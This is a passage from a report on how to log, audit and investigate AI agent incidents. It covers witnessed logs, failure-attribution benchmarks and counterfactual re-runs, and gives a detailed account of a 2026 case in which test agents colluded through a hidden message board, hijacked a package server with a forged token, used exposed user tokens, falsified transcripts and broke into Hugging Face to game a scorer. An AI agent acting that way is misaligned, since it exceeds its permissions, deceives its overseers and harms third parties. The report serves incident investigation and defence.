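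Better signatures cannot show whether the harness left something out of the log, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) demonstrates with a short proof. Applied to payments, the proof compares two histories that leave exactly the same log. In one, the agent made only approved payments. In the other, it also made an unapproved payment that the harness did not record. The signatures are valid in both, so nobody who reads only that log can confirm that every payment was approved. Evidence of one unapproved payment can disprove that claim if the record of approvals is complete, but confirming it requires evidence about every payment.

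Brömme proposes a simple measure of how much the log captured:

C = M / N

N is the number of events that the log should contain, and M is the number of those for which it has a validated record. Suppose the bank's own list shows 200 payments by the agent in November, and the log has matching records for 194 of them:

C = 194 / 200 = 0.97

The company then has to explain the six missing records one by one. The ratio gives a lost record of a €40 payment the same weight as a lost record of the payment to the thief, so 0.97 can be a bad result.

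N must come from a source independent of the log. If the company took N from its own log, it would get 194 out of 194, or 1.00, and the calculation would leave out the missing payments. The bank's list works because the harness doesn't write it, but it covers only payments through that bank. The company would also need the mail gateway's list for emails and the provider's copies for model calls. Reading a file inside the company may leave no outside trace.

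C also fails to detect a record of a payment that never happened. Zhao therefore recommends comparing the two sources in both directions. Even then, a mismatch may not show who acted. In Zhao's constructed example, a verified log contains three emails and the mail gateway shows four, but the fourth could have come from a person using the same account. Similarly, a clerk could have made the six missing payments if the clerk and the agent share a login.

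Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison with a ledger, kept outside the harness, that recorded the traffic between harness and model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. On an earlier set, it detected 109 of 115 altered records but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered ones until the researchers widened the list of exceptions. All the tasks were coding jobs of seven minutes or less.

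Reading a log more carefully is not a reliable way to find altered records. In the same study, the language model with the fewest false alarms detected 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. Human reviewers, judged by the majority vote of three, detected 37% of altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones.

### Who controls the recorder

Accountants have long separated the person who makes a payment from the person who checks the books. Brömme applies the same principle to agents. For the invoice agent, the division could look like this:

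| Task | Who controls it | Who should not |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent and its harness | Finance operations | |
| Recording events and holding the signing keys | Security team | The agent and finance operations |
| Keeping the count and latest hash | An outside audit firm | Anyone in the company |
| Comparing the log with the bank's list | Internal audit | Finance operations and the security team |

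Smaller companies can approximate this with separate keys and an outside auditor who has read-only access. Some of the separation has to be technical, because an agent that can reach its own log may alter it, as agents tried to do in one 2026 incident. Dai and colleagues gave the two parts of the ledger separate database permissions and confined the harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy. No connection bypassed the proxy in 84 runs.

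They still had to trust whoever ran the ledger. To check the ledger, they retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from those runs, and every copy matched exactly. A company could do the same, but only while the provider keeps its copies.

An agent's own report can't replace a separate recorder. Across 5,115 sessions, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that such reports left out an average of 91% of the agents' actions. The omissions aren't necessarily dishonest, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report contained four claims.

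In Tallam's architecture, the reasoning plane instead both decides whether each action may go ahead and produces the evidence record, so every approved action should have one. But an attacker who takes over that program controls both the decision and the evidence, which makes an outside list such as the bank's more important.

The auditor may also be an AI agent. Brömme warns that a misconfigured audit agent could sign and anchor a false finding, and recommends giving it separate keys and having people regularly check its findings against the underlying records. Brömme leaves open whether more evidence about the auditor would solve the problem or only create the same problem for whoever checks that evidence.

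### What it costs to record more

Hashing adds little to the cost of an agent.

| System | Measured cost | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | 22 microseconds per record | 0.24 microseconds to add an item to a plain list |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record | 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging |
| Dai and colleagues' ledger | 2.78 times the size of the records it checks | 1.08 times if it did not keep every rewritten file |

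Bindschaedler and colleagues report that their full system adds 48 microseconds per record, including the 20 that plain logging takes. About one record in a hundred takes much longer, up to 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to close the batch and sign the anchor. Checking a chain is also fast. Nakrani verified 100,000 records in 1.2 seconds. At 512 bytes each, 200 records a day take up about 37 megabytes a year, not counting the full text of the invoices.

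Confidentiality is the harder constraint. A broad log makes it easier to reconstruct a fraud, but it also collects bank details, private emails and trade secrets in one place. Frequent anchors date the records more precisely, but on a public blockchain they also reveal when the company is active. Brömme suggests that the recorder must always capture certain events, such as approvals, refusals, privileged tool calls and policy exceptions, and capture others according to risk. For the invoice agent, the events always captured should include every payment and every change to the supplier file. Leaving out lookups would be risky, because the missing supplier lookup is one of the main facts about run 5518.

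Encryption eases the conflict somewhat. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the public anchor contains no readable content, and the recorder encrypts each record's content with its own key, derived from a key for the whole batch. The company can give the supplier the keys to three records out of a thousand, and the supplier can check those three against the anchor without reading the rest. But a court that obtains the batch key can read everything in the batch.

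The company can also destroy keys, for example when someone has a right to have their data erased. It must destroy or replace the batch key as well as delete the record's own key, because anyone with the batch key can derive the record's key again. The anchor will still show that a record existed, but nobody will be able to read from it which account the agent paid.

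## Working out what happened and why

A witnessed log can establish that nobody has rewritten the records of run 5518, but not why the agent paid the thief. An investigator has to work that out from records that several companies made for other purposes. The work can follow five steps:

1. Gather the records. The company has the context records and the harness log, the model provider may still have its copy of the requests, and the mail host and the bank have logs of their own.
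2. Align them by correcting for differences between clocks and matching the identifiers that each party gave to the same event.
3. Rebuild the sequence of events and mark the gaps.
4. Find the first step that went wrong.
5. Test what caused it by running the agent again with one thing changed.

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attacked agent should contain. They found no reporting standard for such incidents and no agreement on whether a report should only document the event, allow others to reproduce it, or serve as evidence in court.

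### Putting the records in order

Pustozerova and colleagues want records of some easily overlooked facts, including every change to the agent's memory, the identity behind each tool call, and how much freedom the agent had in practice as well as by design. For run 5518, the investigator would need to know whether the payment went out under the agent's own login or a clerk's, and whether anyone approved it.

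Clocks that disagree can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the harness and the bank logged the payment like this (the times are invented):

| Event | Harness's clock | Bank's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Harness sends the order | 14:02:11 | |
| Bank receives the order | | 14:01:58 |
| Bank sends its confirmation | | 14:01:59 |
| Harness receives the confirmation | 14:02:13 | |

The bank can't have received the order before the harness sent it, so the bank's clock is at least 13 seconds behind. The harness can't have received the confirmation before the bank sent it, so the bank's clock is at most 14 seconds behind. If the bank also logged a fraud warning at 14:02:00, the company would seem to have paid 11 seconds after the warning. Correcting for the clock difference shows that the warning came about two seconds after the payment order.

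Matching identifiers is easier if the harness saved the bank's payment reference and the provider's response number next to its own run and step numbers. A browser agent's logs may record only a click at a screen position, in which case the investigator needs the saved page to establish that the click landed on "approve".

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups:

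- **System factors** come from how someone built the agent, including its training data, training methods, system prompt and harness.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, including the task, the tools and the information that the agent received.
- **Cognitive errors** are faults in how the agent observed its input, understood it, decided what to do or carried out the decision. The term describes behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

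To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Tool information mainly helps with contextual factors, and change histories with system factors. Evidence of cognitive errors comes mostly from the model's reasoning, its outputs and the ability to run it again. Applied to the invoice, the framework gives several explanations to test:

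| Kind of cause | Possible cause in run 5518 | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The standing instructions say to pay any invoice that matches a purchase order, and don't mention bank details | The system prompt and its change history |
| Contextual | The invoice had a false account number, and the payment tool accepted any account | The original attachment; the tool's documentation and permissions |
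| Cognitive | The model treated a matching amount as proof that the account was right, or did not request a supplier lookup when it should have | Written reasoning, outputs and re-runs |

All of these can be true at once, and each suggests a different fix. The company can rewrite the instructions, restrict the payment tool or switch to a better model.

A transcript can make a system fault look like the model's mistake. *TRACE* (2026), a study of how to trace failures back to an agent's source material, includes a test case in which an outdated instruction file sets the limit for ordinary payment processing at $50,000, although the current policy sets it at $25,000. The agent therefore sends a $45,000 invoice to the wrong department and ignores two later signs that the procurement team should review it. Someone who read only the later steps might blame the model for ignoring those signs, even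 though the error began with the outdated file.

Public information about an incident often doesn't show what went wrong in the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability that let a malicious email extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The model may have mistaken the email's hidden commands for the user's, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not tell which without Microsoft's activity logs and the model's reasoning.

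### What counts as the first wrong step

Suppose one agent misreads an account number, and a second agent assigned to check it lets the error through. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) would trace the failure to the misreading, because it looks for the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would trace it to the check, because it looks for the point at which failure became inevitable, and the run was still recoverable until the checker missed the error.

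People also disagree when they apply the same definition. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators labelled the same failed run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as legitimate, because annotators can make different assumptions about the correct way to do a task. An investigator should therefore state which definition they used before naming a step.

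### How well software finds the step

Reading a long run takes hours, so researchers have tried to automate it. The Who&When benchmark (2025) contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, a method must name the agent responsible and the decisive step. In the original tests, the best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent and about 14% for identifying the step.

Chen and colleagues argue that the benchmark lacks evidence a developer would have, because its logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. They judged that at least 21% of its failures could not be reliably explained from those logs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, includes full inputs and a working copy of each system. An AI investigator found the right step 30% of the time with the full trace, but only 17% of the time without the inputs and the description of the system. This is good evidence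 for keeping context records. Letting the investigator re-run the system raised the score to 33%, but it fell to 28% if the investigator did not know the correct answer to the original task.

LongRCA Bench has much longer runs. The best method found the responsible agent 51.1% of the time, but always guessing the most commonly blamed role in each group of tasks would have scored 40.3%.

Scores look far better on *Who&When Pro* (2026). It replayed the start of a successful run and then inserted an error, so the exact point where each failure began is known.

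| Benchmark | Failures | Origin of the errors | Average steps per run | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Agents' own mistakes | 22 | About 14% in 2025; 30% to 36% for five methods in 2026 |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Agents' own mistakes | About 27 | 33% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | Agents' own mistakes | 156 | 24%; up to 31.5% on a 200-run subset |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | Inserted by researchers | 7.5 | 91% on text runs |

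Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) got the 91% in *RecordRoute* by training a simple program to rank the steps of a run by their wording. The same approach found only 27% on TraceElephant's natural failures.

Inserted errors appear to leave clues that natural ones do not. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a word-based classifier that read each step in isolation. It still found 95% to 100% of the inserted errors in two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. In one of those systems, written reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost perfectly, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. An investigator should therefore trust only scores from natural failures. Those scores suggest that software can propose steps to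 examine but can't determine which one was decisive.

### Comparing labels with what the agent would have done

All these scores measure agreement with a label, and the label itself may be wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested labels by experiment. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restored the state after various steps, and let the agent continue from each one many times. This gives V(t), the chance of success after step t. The damage done by a step is

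drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

If the agent succeeds in 70% of continuations from just before a step and 20% from just after it, the step lowered its success rate by 50 percentage points.

Four OpenAI models then read the failed runs and marked the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. Shen and colleagues measured the drop directly at 95 of the marked steps and found none at 64. The two newest models also found "mistakes" in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator did little better. Of the steps that person marked, 10 were tested and 5 showed no drop.

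With 16 continuations on each side of most marked steps, the method could easily miss a real drop of ten points. Some failures also build up over many steps, so no single step is clearly decisive. Still, restarting the agent at the point the measurements indicated raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the point a model had labeled slightly lowered it. The method takes a lot of computation, about 331 continuations per run.

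### Running the agent again with one thing changed

A counterfactual re-run tests a cause directly. The investigator restores the recorded context, changes one part of it and lets the agent continue. In an invented example, the company runs the agent 20 times with the altered invoice and 20 times with the genuine one, using a stand-in for the bank so that no money moves. The agent pays the thief's account in 18 of the runs with the altered invoice and in none of the runs with the genuine one.

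If the invoice made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million repeats of the experiment. The true rate at which the agent pays the thief is probably between 70% and 97% with the altered invoice, and between 0% and 16% with the genuine one (95% confidence intervals). A single re-run would have been much weaker evidence, because the agent sometimes did not pay the thief even with the altered invoice.

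Still, this comparison tells the company little that it didn't know. The number ending in 7093 appears only in the altered invoice, and the agent could hardly pay an account whose number it had never received. Other changes would be more informative:

| Change to the recorded context | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Keep 7093, but remove any hidden text from the invoice | Did an injected instruction matter? |
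| Keep 7093, but add the supplier file's entry, which ends in 4410 | Would a lookup have prevented the payment? |
| Keep 7093, but attribute it to the supplier file | Does the agent treat numbers from emails differently? |
| Replace an unrelated passage with neutral text of the same length | Does any edit at all change the result? |

The last two follow *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026). The paper argues that nobody should say an agent failed "because of" something in its history without running such a test or using an estimation method validated against such tests. Editing the history may not be enough if the error also changed the outside world. For instance, if the agent had already overwritten the supplier file, the investigator would have to restore the file too.

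The investigator can also have the model repeat one decision without changing the context. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer service agent that reads a message with a hidden demand for a refund, looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The call that issued the refund only carried out the earlier decision. To find that decision, Shah's software keeps all the steps before a chosen point, has the model decide again from there, and counts how often the bad outcome recurs.

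Redoing the decision at an early, irrelevant step can also change the outcome, because the model then makes every later decision anew, including the one that mattered. Shah therefore selects the latest step where a new decision still clearly changes the outcome.

Dividing responsibility between joint causes requires another method. The thief got paid because the number was false and because the agent did not look up the supplier. Correcting either would have prevented the loss, so each seems fully responsible, and together they seem to account for 200% of it. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, averages the effect of each cause over every order in which the causes could be added. Here it assigns half to each, as a share of the causal effect, not of legal liability. In Shah's test with two necessary steps and one irrelevant step, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the necessary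 steps and about zero to the irrelevant one. Shah validated the software only on artificial examples like this one.

### What can spoil a re-run

Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct for a changed model. Suppose the provider has retired the version that ran in November, and its replacement always looks up the supplier. The agent now pays the thief in 0 of 20 runs with either invoice, and the company might conclude that the false number was harmless. Another 200 runs would lead to the same wrong conclusion. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a study of re-runs in training coding agents, points out that averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift.

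The best safeguard is a control in which the investigator re-runs the agent without changing anything. If the agent rarely repeats its recorded behaviour, the re-runs may be testing a different system, or the original payment may have been unusual. To help distinguish these, the investigator should compare the model version and settings with the record.

Websites and files change as well. A stand-in tool can return the saved copies, but only for calls the agent made in the original run. Run 5518 contains no supplier lookup, so if the agent requests one in a re-run, the investigator has to supply the file as it stood on the day of the payment. This is possible only if the company kept old versions.

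Restoring everything else exactly is difficult. Shen and colleagues could rebuild only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, because the others printed different values each time. Similarly, *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that a model's internal state after reading a saved text can differ from its state when it generated that text.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that comparing restored copies only with one another can miss a faulty restoration. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and made five copies of each. Copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once they saved that too, the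 copies matched the original run for all 24 states. The test used a fixed program in place of a model, and the final result of the task never changed, so it is unclear how much such differences would matter for a real agent.

Repeating a run exactly may be impossible when the model is on a provider's servers, so Shah reports how often the actions match instead of claiming they always will. Running the agent again also takes much longer than checking a stored record. In Hu and colleagues' tests, it took 17 seconds, while checking the record took 1.3 milliseconds.

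### The agent's own explanation

If the company asks the agent afterwards why it paid, the model generates new text from the transcript, and it can give a plausible reason whether or not that reason played any part in the payment. Neely (2026) argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that such an explanation is of very little use in a dispute, where the other side will ask who authorised the deal and within what limits.

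Models may also be poor critics of their own work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment on mathematics and logic problems in which researchers showed models the same false statement either as their own earlier thought or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The models openly corrected the statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. An agent that reviews its own transcript may therefore miss a mistake that it would notice if it came from another source.

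Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because nobody had yet asked it to justify the result. It also helps readers find errors. In Xu and Gao's tests, three models found 56% to 59% of the inserted errors in one agent system, and removing the written reasoning lowered their scores by 42 to 46 points. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning described a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests.

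Baker and colleagues (2025) found that strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning, such as a penalty for reasoning about how to cheat, can lead the model to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. So although a written plan to do something wrong is strong evidence, its absence is only weak evidence of innocence, especially if the provider penalised such plans during training.

An investigator can treat a stated reason as a prediction and test it. Suppose the agent wrote in run 5518 that it paid an €8,400 invoice because the invoice matched the purchase order. The investigator replaces the order with one for €5,000 and runs the agent 20 times. If it still pays the €8,400 in 18 of those runs, the payment did not depend on the match.

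## Investigations of agent incidents in 2026

The largest agent incident of 2026 happened in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike in the invoice case, no single company held most of the records an investigator would want. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, Hugging Face had its own server logs, and much of the remaining evidence was on other companies' machines.

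The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an internal server meant for software packages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

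### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and had connected several signals that together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face later published a technical timeline. According to a summary on noze's company blog, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools raised alerts, but Hugging Face did not give them enough priority or connect them while the attack was under way. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals only near the end of the attack.

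Most of the detail about the intrusion came from logs that Hugging Face did not own. The agents had taken over a code sandbox run by a customer of another company and worked from there. According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with its own platform's logs. If the agents had wiped the sandbox, Hugging Face would have had only the traces on its own servers.

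Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* gives the total as 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and 44% of them fell on Saturday 11 July. The total covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. The company had no separate count of the agents' actions, so it could not work out how complete its record was.

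There were too many actions to read by hand, so Hugging Face used AI to analyze them. It first tried leading commercial models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. Their safeguards blocked the requests, because the material contained real attack commands and an investigator's request looked much like an attacker's. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days and kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials on its own systems. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

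The agents had encoded their traffic, so some of the evidence in the logs was unreadable. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after decoding the traffic.

Hugging Face also could not answer some basic questions from the logs. On 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it or who was running that model. Its later summary refers to "the agent", although hundreds took part. Commands in a log show what an agent did, but not its instructions or reasoning, so Hugging Face had to infer the motive. It concluded that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test.

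### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report describes several occasions on which people at the company noticed the agents' activity before anyone connected it to Hugging Face.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that nobody needs to stop it |
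| 5 July | After the package server fails, responders find that someone has gained administrator access to it. They take it offline and preserve its storage |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
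| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first confirmed data leak from Hugging Face's servers and almost eight weeks after the internal team's observation in May.

The responders on 27 June had already worked out that agents were using the server as a message board, so a lack of records doesn't explain the delay. In early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. The company concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Under its new procedure, staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is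 false.

On 19 July, an attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered an alert that led responders to a separate intrusion into Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The companies needed identifiers from both sets of evidence to establish that they were investigating the same event.

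Many of the research agents also shared one login for the package server, which makes the server's log a poor guide to which agent did what. The "accounts payable" login that two clerks and three agents shared causes the same problem.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what to look for, so this incident is an easy test of it. A warning also achieves little if the people who receive it let the run continue, as happened after the alert of 27 June.

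### Six days on site

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behaviour from inside OpenAI. They worked there for six days in total, on three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Besides talking to nine OpenAI researchers, they had two main sources:

- about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run and including its full written reasoning
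- a copy of 1.2 million entries from the main message board, most of them fragments of files, which came to about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files

OpenAI selected the transcripts. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added the results of a broader search for any agent that had used the main board. Until the third visit, Wijk and colleagues had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in some joint project. They then learned that it was the name of an agent, one of the main organisers, which had assigned work to many others.

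The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times in the time available. The investigators estimated them instead, and their estimates agree well with OpenAI's timeline. For example, they place the first leak from Hugging Face's servers at about 04:40 on 11 July, and OpenAI places it at 04:38. This agreement is only modest evidence that the times are accurate, since both timelines rely on OpenAI's data. The accounts differ on some details. The investigators write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14.

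To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. The agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but most transcripts had small gaps, so Wijk and colleagues believe they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. If that figure rests only on the 100 messages, it has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The check uses the board as its independent list of activity, so it would miss agents that took part without posting there.

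About 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, although OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs. A separate record of the tool traffic, like the ledger Dai and colleagues tested, could have settled the question.

### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand. They found errors they had missed for some time, and they expect that others remain. They say they could not have done the work in six days without AI.

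The analysing agents repeatedly accepted too readily the reasoning of the agents they were reading about. Wijk calls the analysing agents "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Their summaries may therefore make the attackers seem better intentioned or more impressive than they were. This fits the weak benchmark results on natural failures.

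The investigators also relied on a model that was itself under investigation, since about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident that they would have detected any. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using an unrelated model, GLM-5.2, though that model may have made mistakes.

### What the inquiry could establish about causes

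The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The company had stopped the model on 25 July, four days before the first visit. This was a sensible way to contain the danger, but it meant the investigators could not re-run the agents under different conditions to test, for example, whether the same agents would have joined the attack if their tasks had been solvable. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so someone may still be able to run such tests.

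The records nevertheless contain evidence of all three kinds of cause that Ezell and colleagues distinguish. The clearest contextual factor is that many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have got a perfect score without attacking anyone. The agents' written reasoning indicates that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Hugging Face concluded instead that they came to steal solutions, and OpenAI largely agreed in its report. The inquiry's account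 deserves more weight than Hugging Face's because it draws on the agents' reasoning, but it depends partly on the credulous summaries.

The evidence for a system factor comes only from OpenAI. The company reviewed past training runs and found that agents had sometimes received rewards after communicating through improvised channels, and that the more serious cases became more common as training went on. The outside investigators did not examine training because it was beyond their remit.

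### The dispute over scope and redaction

OpenAI set the period for the inquiry, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The period excluded the message boards in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July. The questions did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI responded.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so many appear only in paraphrase. It also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but the terms let the investigators say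 if they disagreed with OpenAI about an important redaction.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the inquiry covered a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He considers the attack on OpenAI's own systems more useful for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that trade secrets do not justify limiting access, because outside assessors already examine nuclear and aircraft systems.

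OpenAI replied that it had invited the investigators and supported publication, and that it would use the experience to improve later investigations. OpenAI's own report covers the whole period from May, but in less depth. The investigators also defend the arrangement, describing the staff as forthcoming and noting that OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

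Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their report is good evidence about the week it covers. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its wider investigation, but no outsider has published a comparable study of the remaining internal records.

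The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Investigators in the July and August inquiry could do neither with the main model.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. The agreement with one of them, Apollo Research, lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. The magazine Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can still withhold information and choose which employees Apollo may interview. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements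 but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Traces left in public

OpenAI could restrict access to its internal logs but not to the evidence the agents had left on the open internet. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, uses only public evidence and describes conduct that the earlier reports had not, such as the agents ignoring a warning from Hugging Face.

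Another group of outsiders found about 18,000 posts on public wikis by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* treats these posts as separate from the Hugging Face attack. One wiki's settings keep every edit of more than 64 characters and another's keep those of more than 100, so a few deleted pages are lost. The researchers had the posts but not the agents' reasoning, which they expect would reveal much more about their motives.

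### Earlier and smaller incidents

In May, two months before the July attack, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Anthropic and Meta have also reported smaller cases, according to The Indian Express.

OpenAI's agents had already used Hugging Face without permission on 26 May. Agents working on an unrelated research task found six publicly exposed Hugging Face user tokens. They used the tokens to create a repository and set up a small program that relayed their requests to the internet. OpenAI says it has no evidence of a connection with the July attack. Because the tokens belonged to real users, the agents may have appeared as those users in Hugging Face's logs.

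The takeover of OpenAI's package server began a month later, on 26 June. An agent submitted a forged token, and a flaw in the server made it return a valid one with administrator rights. Agents then created their own accounts on the server. Responders discovered this on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had made the server unavailable.

The replacement server started without the old messages. If OpenAI had not preserved the first server's storage, the earlier message board might have survived only in the agents' transcripts.

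| Incident | Who could hold evidence | Delay | What the record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI had transcripts and the message board. Hugging Face had platform logs and the logs it recovered from an outside sandbox | OpenAI informed Hugging Face nine days after the first confirmed leak | A separate login for each agent, a time for every action, and someone responsible for connecting the alerts |
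| Use of Hugging Face on 26 May | OpenAI had a log of the agents' web requests. Hugging Face could have had platform logs | OpenAI's report described it about three months later | A way for Hugging Face to tell an agent from the owner of the token |
| Takeover of the package server | OpenAI had the server's preserved storage | Responders found it nine days after it began | A separate login for each agent, and an alert for every new administrator account |
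| Posts on public wikis | The wikis had the posts. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning | The outsiders' best guess is that activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI's staff found out | A copy of every edit, however short, and the reasoning behind the posts |

Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI sooner in July if the traffic had been labelled as coming from agents, with the name of their operator. South and colleagues' identity tokens could carry that information, but an agent that is already evading its limits may leave them out, so the operator would have to add the tokens at a gateway that the agent cannot alter or avoid.

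## What laws and standards require, and what agent makers document

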